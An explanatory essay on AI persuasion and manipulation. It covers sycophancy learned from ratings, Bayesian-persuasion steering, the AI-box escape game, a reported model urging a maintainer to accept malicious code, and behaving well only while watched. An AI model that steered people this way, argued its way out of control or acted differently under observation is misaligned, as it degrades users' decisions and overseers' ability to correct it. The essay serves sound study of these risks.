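# Could a learning system be dangerous through the way it deals with people? Models of human response, influence and threat models

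## The question and the background it needs

Some computer programs learn how to deal with people from the way people react to them. For example, people might ask an assistant questions about household money and rate each answer from one to five. The developers want good advice, so they repeatedly adjust the program to make answers like those rated five more common and answers like those rated two rarer. The advice improves because people can often recognize sound advice. But the assistant may also learn patterns in the ratings that have nothing to do with money. Perhaps people who write excitedly about a plan give lower ratings to any answer that opens with the risks, and a warning lowers the rating less if it follows a compliment.

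So the assistant learns about the person as well as the task, though nobody set out to teach it that. Whether such learning can be dangerous is a question in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A program that can predict how people will react to its words could, in principle, also choose its words to produce a particular reaction. The feared outcomes range from flattery that costs someone their savings to an AI system that persuades people to give up control over it, and most of the dispute is about how big a step it is from the first to the second.

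### The rated assistant in technical terms

The assistant is a learning system: a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback, rather than from instructions written by hand, as in older software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, describes how current systems work. The program contains a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs do better by some measure. A chatbot first trains on a vast amount of text, from which it learns language and general knowledge. A second stage shapes how it behaves. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the program's outputs and training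 makes the outputs they prefer more likely.

The reward is the score that training raises. For the money assistant, the reward is the client's rating, which is only a rough measure of good advice. Suppose a client asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. Write her rating as *r* = *q* + *p*, where *q* reflects how sound the answer is and *p* reflects how it makes her feel. A cautious answer might get *q* = 3 and *p* = 0, for a total of 3. A warm endorsement that mentions the risk only in its last line might get *q* = 1 and *p* = 3, for a total of 4. Training uses only the totals, so it favours the endorsement. If she gave her rating two years later, when she knew whether the restaurant had survived, she might well rate the cautious answer higher. Bengio and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean AI systems' tendency to flatter or validate users even when this makes their answers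 less accurate.

The assistant's human model is whatever inside it lets it predict how people will respond. A sophisticated system might have a detailed model of the client's beliefs and wishes, but a much cruder one also counts. For example, the assistant has a human model if exclamation marks in a question shift it towards encouragement because people who use them have rated encouragement more highly. Having a human model isn't sinister. A tutoring program needs to predict when a pupil is about to give up in order to teach well.

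Influence here means any change a system causes in what people believe, want or do. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, Anna Gausen similarly defines it as convincing someone to act, believe or feel in a way they otherwise would not have. Both definitions are neutral and cover sound advice as well as flattery. Manipulation, which works by bypassing or degrading a person's reasoning, is a narrower category with disputed boundaries. Gausen also stresses that influence depends on more than the model. The same message may affect one person and not another, and its effect can grow over a long relationship or vary with the setting. A system's outputs alone therefore cannot show how much influence it has.

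So far the assistant only answers questions. If it is given access to the client's email and bank account and told to arrange a mortgage, it becomes an agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, including messages to people, to complete a task. It now writes to brokers, answers their queries and asks the client to approve each stage. Her approval used to be only a judgement of a finished answer, but now the task also can't move to the next step without it.

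A threat model, a term from computer security, describes who or what causes a harm, through which channel, under which conditions and with what result. In the restaurant case, the cause is an assistant trained on ratings, the channel is its advice, the condition is that the client trusts it and asks nobody else, and the result is that she loses her savings.

### Four conditions for a catastrophe

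The loss of one household's savings is a much smaller harm than a catastrophe, and arguments that go from one to the other tend to conflate several claims. Four conditions have to hold for such an argument to succeed.

1. Prediction: the system can predict how people will respond to its outputs, well enough for the prediction to make a difference to which output it produces. This excludes the pocket calculator with a faulty chip, which may mislead an engineer badly but contains nothing that bears on how engineers react.
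2. Selection: training or planning selects the outputs for those responses, towards an end the people would not endorse. This excludes a system that could predict people's reactions and makes no use of the fact, and it excludes the tutor that times its encouragement to keep a willing pupil at work.
3. Effect: people are moved, and they do not correct it. This excludes the attempt that falls flat, and also the successful one that a colleague spots the next morning, in time to undo it.
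4. Reach: what people then do has grave consequences. This excludes the restaurant. The harm to the client is real, but it stops with her, and it would take decisions by people with unusual power, or by a great many people at once, to carry it further.

The danger requires prediction, selection, effect and reach together in the same case. If one system predicts people very well and another influences them strongly, it doesn't follow that any single system does both for a bad end. The chance of catastrophe by this route is the chance of prediction, times the chance of selection given prediction, times the chance of effect given those two, times the chance of reach given the other three. For illustration, a reader who puts each of these factors at one half should put the chance of catastrophe by this route at one in sixteen.

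That arithmetic can also understate the risk. Each factor is the chance that a condition holds given the earlier ones, and meeting the earlier conditions may make the later ones more likely. A richer model of humans helps a system predict people, and presumably helps it influence them too. Also, one in sixteen would be the chance for a single system in a single situation. AI systems hold a huge number of conversations every day, so a combination that is rare in any one of them could still occur somewhere, though in most conversations the fourth condition will fail because nothing important depends on them.

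Breaking any one of the conditions is enough to prevent the harm. Developers might act on selection by changing the reward so that training no longer favours the flattering answer. The client might act on effect by asking a second adviser, and a bank might act on reach by refusing to let one person's approval release a large sum. The last two measures would work even if nobody understood how the assistant worked internally.

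### Influence without a human manipulator

People can also use AI to influence other people. A fraudster may have a chatbot write his letters, and a government may have one write its propaganda. In those cases a person chooses the goal and the program supplies skill or volume. With the money assistant, nobody wanted the flattery. The developers and the client both asked for good advice, but training made the assistant tend to please her. The worry about learning systems as such concerns this second kind of influence, which comes from the system itself.

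Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they place influence and manipulation under malicious use. But they also note that some harms, such as dependence on AI, are unintended, and that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. Influence from the system itself therefore doesn't fit into a single category. It could be a malfunction in one product, a slow change across a society, or the means by which a system escapes oversight.

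Some cases are borderline. A company that rewards its chatbot for the time people spend with it has chosen the measure, and may profit from whatever raises it, but has not chosen what the chatbot says to keep them there. This case belongs with the money assistant, because the chatbot learned the method in training. It would not belong there if the company had instructed the chatbot to make users feel guilty about leaving, because the company would then have chosen the method.

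Some evidence applies to both kinds of influence. When a researcher tells a chatbot to change volunteers' minds about a tax and then measures how much their views shift, the result bears on the third condition, effect, because people presumably respond to an argument in much the same way whoever wanted it made. The result has almost no bearing on selection, because the researcher chose the goal and the chatbot only followed an instruction.

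### Where the worry comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that would far exceed human intelligence. He listed six "superpowers" that could help such a machine take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. It explains that a machine would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards desired actions. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) calls this power "social and psychological modeling and manipulation", which makes it clearer that the power depends on a human model. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.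 The four conditions are much less demanding, and a system that could persuade a few well-placed officials might satisfy them without having any superpower.

Critics doubted that intelligence turns into power so readily. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, asked whether a superintelligent machine might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far larger brain but no corresponding power over them. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that the difficulty of improving at particular tasks limits explosive growth in machine intelligence. Persuasion could be hard to improve at because the listener can always decline to listen. By contrast, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a superhuman persuader to an intelligent adult who talks a child into something against the child's interests. The comparison illustrates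 a large gap in ability, but it assumes that the gap will be that large and leaves out that adults can consult one another. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that the danger could arise before superintelligence. In a post that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

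An earlier source of the worry is a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, first played in 2002. He was arguing with people who proposed to keep such a system in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its makers. He held that it would persuade someone to let it out. When they answered that no words could make them do so, he offered a bet. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper in a private chat of at least two hours, and he would pay ten dollars if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end. He won that game in March and a second one, for twenty dollars, in July. His later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, describes three more games against people who had offered him stakes in the thousands. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped playing.

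The first two games had hardly any rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote a full set afterwards. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words does not count, because the release must be voluntary. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, may not consult friends, and has sole power over the decision. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player may declare that the gatekeeper now has one. Neither player may disclose anything but the outcome unless both consent.

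The results do show that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists. At least two people who had said they could not imagine any argument that would make them open the box then opened it after a typed conversation with another person. Other players have had similar results, as in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

Five games against opponents who had sought out the challenge are not enough to estimate how often this would happen, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He kept his method secret so that onlookers could not tell themselves they would have resisted that particular argument, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would work outside a game. Both of his losses came in the three games played for high stakes. This fits the suspicion that a gatekeeper with only ten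 dollars at risk has little to lose by following an interesting story to its end, but three games are too few to establish it.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* objects that prison guards seldom release their prisoners, even prisoners cleverer than they are, and that Yudkowsky probably could not talk his way out of a real cell in a few hours. This is a good objection, but a guard's position differs from the gatekeeper's. A guard can walk away from the conversation, has colleagues, and has no right to free anybody. The written rules of the game remove all three protections. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers and left them for others to try.

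All these games give evidence about only one of the four conditions, effect, and only for a person who is alone. The human player already understood people and wanted to win, so the games cannot show whether training would give a machine that understanding or that goal. The rules provided reach by putting the whole decision in one person's hands.

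## What makes an interaction strategic

The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game knew that the other player was choosing every sentence to get the box open, and could plan for it. A person who types a sum into a calculator doesn't need to plan this way. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, makes this difference precise. It also shows that someone who reasons perfectly and knows an adviser's aims can still do what suits the adviser.

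### Fixed surroundings and other choosers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains the difference between strategic and parametric choices with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, and one carries a 20% risk from cobras. The traveller takes the safe bridge, because the rocks and cobras don't respond to the traveller's plans. A choice like this is called parametric, since the person choosing can treat the surroundings as fixed.

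Now suppose an armed pursuer waits on the far bank and can watch only one bridge. The pursuer will probably watch the safe bridge because it is the obvious choice. That gives the fugitive a reason to cross elsewhere, but the pursuer can follow that reasoning too. The solution is for the fugitive to choose at random with the right odds. If the pursuer never misses and cares only that the fugitive dies, the fugitive does best by taking the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, and survives about 60% of the time whichever bridge the pursuer watches. The fugitive takes the cobra bridge most often because the pursuer has the least reason to guard it.

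An interaction is strategic when one party's best choice depends on how another will respond, and the party chooses with that response in mind. It is not enough that other people affect the result. *Strategic Interaction*, a textbook chapter, points out that they may do so even when someone has an option that is best whatever the others do. For example, a shopkeeper may lose trade whenever a rival cuts prices, but still do best to open at nine every day.

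Poker illustrates how much strategy can add to a game's complexity. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) estimates that two-player Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals if nobody bets. With even a restricted form of betting, the figure rises to around a billion billion. Players must work out what each bet reveals about the hidden cards, allow for bluffs, and choose their own bets for the reactions they will produce.

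### Replies, leaders and cheap talk

A best response is the choice that gives one party the best result, given what the others do. If everyone else drives on the left, a driver's best response is to drive on the left too.

In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one party moves first and the other sees that move before responding. A café that prints its menu for the year should predict how the café opposite will price its coffee in response, and choose the prices that do best given that response. A chatbot's answer also comes before the user's rating, so a system that could predict ratings would be in the leader's position.

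Economists call a message "cheap talk" when it is free to send and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can convey only rough categories this way. Suppose a decorator knows how many hours a job needs, and the client knows only that anything from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The decorator would like the client to budget 10 hours more than the job needs, so the client can't trust an exact figure. But the decorator can credibly say "short" for jobs under 30 hours and "long" for the rest, and the client can respond by budgeting 15 or 65 hours respectively. For a job of exactly 30 hours, the decorator would like a budget of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. The decorator therefore prefers the 15-hour budget for shorter jobs and the 65-hour budget for longer ones,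 and has no reason to use the wrong word. With a bias of 10 hours, the decorator could not credibly use more than two categories.

A speaker can convey information in finer categories when their interests are closer to the listener's. At the extremes, according to a lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), speakers who share the listener's interests can reveal everything, while speakers with directly opposed interests can convey nothing useful.

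### The reviewer and the manager

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines what a speaker can achieve by choosing in advance what to find out, when they must report the results truthfully. In its example, a prosecutor chooses the tests and witnesses for an investigation and must then give the judge the full result. The same setup fits an AI reviewer that screens projects for a manager.

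Suppose 30 of every 100 projects are good, and the manager knows this. She values approving a good project and refusing a bad one equally, so she approves a project whenever she thinks the chance that it is good is at least 0.5. The reviewer's reward is the number of projects she approves, good or bad. If the reviewer tells her nothing, her estimate stays at 0.3 and she approves none. If it tells her which projects are good, she approves those 30.

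A different reporting rule doubles that number, even if she has read the rule and understood it. The reviewer says "go" for all 30 good projects and for 3/7 of the 70 bad ones, which adds another 30. It says "stop" for the remaining 40. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives her belief after "go":

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough, so she approves. She approves 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of projects, although she knows that 70% of all projects are bad.

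The reviewer can achieve this without lying, just by choosing a lenient test over a stricter one. "Go" might mean that the project passed a test that all good projects and three in seven bad ones pass.

No reporting rule can get this manager to approve more than 60% of projects. She approves only when at least half the projects that get the same report are good, so at most 30 bad projects can be approved along with the 30 good ones. In general, if a share *m* of projects is good and she approves at a belief of *t* or more, the best rule gets a share *m*/*t* of all projects approved, as long as *m* is below *t*. Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs average to the 0.3 she started with, and here they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The reviewer gains because "stop" lowers the manager's belief to zero without losing any approvals, since she would have refused those projects anyway.

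The manager gains nothing from this. Without a reviewer she would refuse everything and be right about 70 projects in 100. Under the 60% rule she correctly approves 30 and correctly refuses 40, which is 70 again. Plain reporting would have made her right every time. Yet each of her choices is reasonable given what she knows, because after a "go" approving is as good a bet as refusing. The reviewer can steer her decision by controlling what she learns beforehand, even though she is fully rational and knows how the steering works.

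She would be worse off if she were more lenient. If she lowered her approval threshold to 0.4, the reviewer could get 75 projects through, 45 of them bad. Her preferences would be closer to the reviewer's, but she would learn less from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow note the contrast with earlier work on cheap talk, where closer preferences lead to more informative communication.

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that an AI system could be at least as persuasive as true evidence allows. Binder has in mind proposals that benefit both sides, but the reviewer's case illustrates that true evidence can also strongly influence people without benefiting them.

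### What happens when the assumptions fail

The 60% rule works only if the reviewer keeps to it. When a project is bad, the reviewer would always do better by saying "go" than "stop". But if it said "go" every time, the manager would learn nothing from the word, her belief would stay at 0.3 and she would approve nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore assume that the speaker can commit to a rule in advance, as a school does with a grading policy. They also show that a speaker who can't commit never gains more than one who can. A deployed program with fixed weights comes fairly close to meeting the assumption, because it applies the same rule until someone retrains it.

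It is less likely that the manager would know the rule. If she wrongly takes "go" to mean that a project is certainly good, the reviewer can say it about all hundred. She then approves them all and is right about only 30, far fewer than with no reviewer. Knowing the rule protects her from doing worse on average than she would with no reviewer, because a rational listener with accurate beliefs about a source can't be worse off on average for hearing it.

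The reviewer can also be mistaken about her. If she actually needs a belief of 0.6 to approve, the rule built for 0.5 wins no approvals, while plain reporting would have won 30. Robertson adds loss aversion to the courtroom example, so the judge feels losses more strongly than equal gains, and finds that a prosecutor who underestimates this aversion can't persuade the judge at all. Steering a careful listener therefore takes a fairly accurate model of that person, or some process that finds the right rule without one.

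An independent test may not reduce approvals, because the reviewer can adjust to it. Suppose a test catches half the bad projects that reach the manager. Under the original rule, this would cut approvals to 45. But a reviewer that allowed for the test could say "go" for 60 of the 70 bad projects. The test would catch 30 of those, and the manager would again approve 60 projects, 30 bad and 30 good. To prevent this, the test has to be strong enough that the reviewer can't make up for it. A test that caught 80% of bad projects would hold approvals to 44 even if the reviewer said "go" every time.

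The manager might instead check the evidence itself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of cases between cheap talk and verifiable evidence, which a speaker can withhold but not falsify. If the evidence is verifiable and she knows which results the reviewer has, she can treat any missing result as bad news, and the reviewer gains nothing by hiding it.

A second adviser helps if its interests or its information differ from the first's. Agreement from another copy of the same program would add nothing. An adviser that benefits from refusals would be an obstacle to the reviewer, because it could run further tests on the "go" projects and would need only to push her belief that a project is good slightly below 0.5. Against such an opponent, the reviewer does best to report plainly, since further tests can't undermine a project that is certainly good, and approvals fall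 back to 30.

Repeated dealings matter mainly when the manager misunderstood the rule at first. A manager who thought "go" meant certainty will notice after twenty approvals that about ten have failed, and will start to trust the word less. One who knew the rule expected those failures and learns nothing from them. How quickly a manager learns also depends on how soon failures show. If a bad project takes three years to collapse, she may approve hundreds before her trust starts to fall.

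Economists and AI researchers have begun to apply the model to AI. In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2022) asked on an online forum whether it could help people learn from persuasive AI systems, and got two sceptical replies. Eric Neyman answered that developers choose the system's reward and could simply penalise it for withholding information. He thought the harder problem was getting the system to tell the truth, which the model assumes it does. Charlie Steiner objected that a real system might influence people by means other than evidence. Both points limit how far the reviewer's case applies to AI, though Neyman's remedy requires developers to know what the system is withholding. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies the game-theoretic account to language models, and gives the expense and subjectivity of studies with human judges as one reason for doing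 so.

### Threats, promises and commitment

The reviewer changed only what the manager knew. Kamenica (2019) points out that people can also influence behaviour by making an act easier or by changing the incentives for it. Threats change incentives by attaching a penalty to refusal, and promises do so by attaching a reward to compliance.

Either one works only if the other party believes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a landowner threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant unless the neighbour sells a plot at a low price. The plant would spoil the landowner's own land too, so the neighbour can ignore the threat. The landowner then signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with a clause that cancels it only if the purchase goes through. The landowner must now build the plant if the neighbour refuses, so the neighbour has a reason to sell.

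Promises have the same weakness. Two poachers plan to hunt an antelope and sell it, but the one with the truck could drive off with it. If the other fits the truck with an alarm that only he can switch off, the driver has to wait for him and share the money. The driver also benefits from losing the chance to cheat, because without the alarm there would have been no hunt. Visibly giving up an option can therefore help in a strategic choice, whereas in a parametric choice an extra option can never hurt, since one can ignore it.

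Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the game of Chicken to show how commitments can be dangerous. Two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. If neither swerves, each scores −10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other to choose between −1 and −10, so the other driver does better to swerve. Both drivers therefore have a reason to commit early, but if they do it at the same time, they crash. Clifton worries that AI systems might enter such commitment races, and the same reasoning appears in arguments about bargaining or war between AI systems and humanity. Close monitoring may reveal a dangerous commitment in time to stop it, but greater transparency could also encourage such commitments, because throwing out the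 steering wheel is only worth doing if the other driver can see it.

The manager can use commitment as well. Suppose company policy forbids her to approve any batch of projects unless at least 90% are good. The reviewer's best rule now gets only three bad projects approved along with the 30 good ones, so she decides correctly on 97 of every 100 projects. This works only if she cannot waive the policy. If she could, she would be tempted to approve batches with 60% good projects, and the reviewer would have no reason to offer better ones.

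### Five systems

A chess engine meets the definition of strategic choice because it picks each move by working through the possible replies. But a standard engine does not need a model of human players, since it looks for the strongest reply whoever the opponent is. It would need one if its designers rewarded it for setting traps that beginners fall into.

A weather forecast influences whether people take umbrellas, but it isn't strategic, because their response doesn't affect the rain and the forecaster gives the same figure however they respond. A forecaster who exaggerated a storm to get people to leave the coast would be acting strategically towards them.

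The spam filter is harder to classify. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past it, so the best filter depends on their response. But a filter that learns from last month's mail doesn't take their next move into account. Manheim observes that many systems treat the behaviour of others as noise, and such a filter does much the same. Only the spammers are acting strategically, even if regular retraining makes the two look like players taking turns. An engineer who predicted the spammers' next rewrite and designed the filter around it would be the leader in a leader-follower game.

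Whether a navigation app acts strategically depends on how it makes its forecasts. Forecasting that a road is clear can fill it with cars. If the app only extrapolates from current speeds, it doesn't account for this effect, and any jam it causes is accidental. An app that estimates how many drivers will follow each recommendation and spreads them over several roads is acting strategically, probably to the benefit of most drivers.

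A negotiating agent fits the definition most fully. An agent told to buy a used car chooses its opening offer by predicting the seller's counter-offer, decides how much of the buyer's budget to reveal, and may threaten to walk away. It does this even if it is honest and both buyer and seller gain. Strategic choice alone therefore does not meet the second of the four conditions, selection, because selection also requires an end that the people involved would not endorse.

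### Strategy in the system and strategy in its training

The negotiating agent works out its offers as it goes along, but the money assistant that learned to put a compliment before a warning may not work anything out. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for the research group Forethought, calls these two cases strategic and metastrategic persuasion. Persuasion is strategic when the system itself pursues the effect, as in a deliberate lie. It is metastrategic when a process one level above the system has shaped its dispositions, as when training produces sycophancy. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026), a review of research at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a model that tried to persuade the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code during a cybersecurity test. This looks like strategic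 persuasion.

Training alone could produce the reviewer's 60% rule. Suppose the program reports accurately at first, each round of training slightly reinforces whatever raised approvals, and the manager tracks how often "go" turns out well. Saying "go" for a few more bad projects raises approvals, so the program does it more often, until it says "go" for about 3/7 of them. Beyond that level, she stops approving and the reward falls to zero. Training would therefore tend to stop near that level, although nobody chose the rule and nothing in the program needs to represent her threshold.

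In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the philosopher Jon Elster describes a similar process in biology. He argues that natural selection accepts any small change that helps now. It can't turn down a good change to wait for a better one, or accept a harmful change for a later gain, and Elster regards both abilities as crucial to human choice. Training in small steps has a comparable weakness. If the reviewer had started by saying "go" for 60% of the bad projects, the manager would put the chance that a "go" project was good at about 0.42 and approve nothing. A slightly more honest rule would still win no approvals, so training would have no improvement to reinforce. A system that reasoned about the manager could switch directly to saying "go" for 3/7 of the bad projects.

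The parallel with biology is limited, because developers can reward a whole sequence of actions, and training can then favour a concession whose benefit comes ten messages later. Elster also holds that natural selection, which has no foresight, produced human beings, who have it. Training might likewise produce a system that plans.

One way to tell a habit from a plan is to change the circumstances. If the manager raised her threshold to 0.6, a reviewer with a trained habit would keep reporting by the old rule and win no approvals until the next round of training. A reviewer that reasoned about her could adjust as soon as it learned of the change. Retraining that rewards accurate reports should gradually remove a habit, but a system that reasons about its trainers could report accurately while they are watching and return to the old rule afterwards.

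## Influence, persuasion and manipulation: where the lines fall

The AI reviewer that got 60 of every 100 projects approved never lied to the manager, and she knew its rule. Whether it manipulated her depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers don't agree on a definition. The same chatbot remark can count as manipulation under one definition and as ordinary persuasion under another, but lawmakers and safety testers still have to choose one.

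### Manipulation and its neighbours

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as an umbrella term for influence that a person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Suppose a client asks an assistant whether to invest in a new restaurant. Showing her how many new restaurants fail is rational persuasion, but telling her that all her friends would invest exploits her wish to fit in. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about his body in the same session.

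Deceiving people means giving them false beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also rely entirely on truths. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and so talks about real, recent crashes.

Coercion leaves a person's reasoning intact but removes their acceptable alternatives. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has usually reasoned well. The landowner who signed a contract to build a sewage plant came closer to coercing the neighbour than to manipulating them, because the neighbour understood the threat correctly and responded sensibly.

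Nudges are harder to classify. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that steer people towards better choices. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Some defenders of nudging argue that a surgeon has to phrase the risk somehow, so choosing the phrasing can't be manipulation. Noggle replies that a man on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Like the surgeon, an AI assistant has to word every answer somehow, and it matters whether training selected that wording for its effect.

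### What makes influence manipulative

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case, if it worked as people imagine. Taken strictly, this idea excludes most of what people call manipulation, because guilt trips, nagging and flattery all give their targets something to think about. A looser version that counts any non-rational influence includes too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for a job interview.

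Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. On their view, manipulators affect people's decisions in ways those people are not, and could not easily become, aware of, typically by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. The money assistant fits this definition well. The client reads the compliment, but she can't see the reason it is there, which is that similar compliments raised earlier ratings.

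Some manipulation is obvious, which is a problem for definitions that require it to be hidden. A teenager who nags for a phone, for example, hides nothing. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, imagines an expert in online marketing who starts to see advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She had no plans for children and knows why the advertisements appear, but she begins to have doubts anyway. Klenk also objects that if hiddenness were essential, an attempt would stop being manipulation as soon as the target saw through it. Whether something counted as manipulation would then depend on how alert the target was, and governments might conclude that they should train the public to be more alert and leave the manipulators alone. A defender of the definition could reply that a failed attempt at hidden influence is still *attempted* manipulation, but that doesn't account for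 the baby advertisements, which succeed with someone who has seen through them.

Noggle's early account, from 1996, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting state must actually be faulty or the manipulator must only believe it is. The second version is hard to apply to a program that may have no beliefs about which states are faulty.

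Trickery doesn't explain nagging either, so some philosophers also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. In a standard example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, still unconvinced, takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. In 2025 Noggle proposed that pressure and trickery both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, as when a parent buys the phone to end the nagging. Shlomo Cohen instead argues that no set of conditions captures every case, and that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest examples.

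Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. It has two conditions:

- the manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method;
- the manipulator disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

On Klenk's account, a car salesman manipulates a buyer if he would have praised the buyer's taste whether or not the praise gave the buyer any information about the car. The test concerns the method of influence, so people with good aims can also manipulate. Parents who know why a child should go to bed, but use whatever trick works, count as manipulating the child, though Klenk suspects that this is often permissible.

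Indifference to reasons describes training on ratings well, because such training reinforces a pleasing phrase whether or not it informed the client. But Klenk's first condition requires an aim, and it is unclear whether the assistant has one.

### Four things to measure

Carroll and colleagues asked how researchers could recognise manipulation by AI systems whose designers never intended it. They describe four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. All four are useful, but each causes problems as part of a definition.

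A training setup gives a system an incentive to influence people when changing them can raise its reward. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's outputs, through people's states, to its reward. A system with the incentive may still never learn to manipulate people if it has too little data or training. Manipulation can also occur without the incentive, because language models train on novels and web pages that contain manipulative dialogue, and can reproduce it even if they were never rewarded for its effect on a reader.

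Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They don't claim that it has a mind. One test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adjusts to keep its influence, just as raising the manager's threshold would show whether a reviewer was following a habit or a plan. But researchers disagree about what counts as planning, and it is hard to tell from a model's internal workings how it represents the world. A system that tries outputs at random during training will sometimes produce a manipulative one, and a definition that leaves out intent would count even a single accident as manipulation, which hardly seems right. But intent alone does not make influence manipulative, since a tutor who openly plans a lesson also has intent.

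Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware of this is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead test how well people can predict what the system will do. Covertness alone does not make an influence manipulative. For example, a nurse who helps with an operation affects the patient without the patient noticing, but isn't manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because they argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Klenk's marketing expert is a counterexample, since she knew about the advertisements' influence but never assented to it, and the advertisements left all her options open.

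Manipulation can help people, although harm seems the most important axis for distinguishing it from other influence. Noggle imagines a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. Honest advice can also do harm, so harm doesn't establish manipulation. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulative, so that they don't have to judge harm. By that definition, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn is manipulative, yet it would be useless if it had no influence on them.

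### Worse than what?

To measure harm, researchers need a baseline to compare the person with. Suppose someone joins a video platform, and over a year their hostility to a rival political party rises from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale. How much of that increase should count as harm done by the platform?

The simplest baseline is the person's initial state, which would attribute all 20 points to the platform. But people would also change without the platform, and many changes are good. For example, a news service changes its readers' beliefs every day by keeping them informed.

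A second baseline is natural drift, meaning how the person would have changed without the system. If similar people who didn't use it went from 40 to 55, the platform accounts for only 5 points. If they went from 40 to 65, it reduced hostility by 5, although its user still became more hostile. It is hard to decide what "without the system" means. Carroll and colleagues list several possibilities, including random recommendations, posts in date order, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. If people drift to 55 with posts in date order and to 45 with no platform, the same platform is responsible for either 5 points or 15. A system that matches natural drift also isn't necessarily good for people, since some would become more extreme if left alone.

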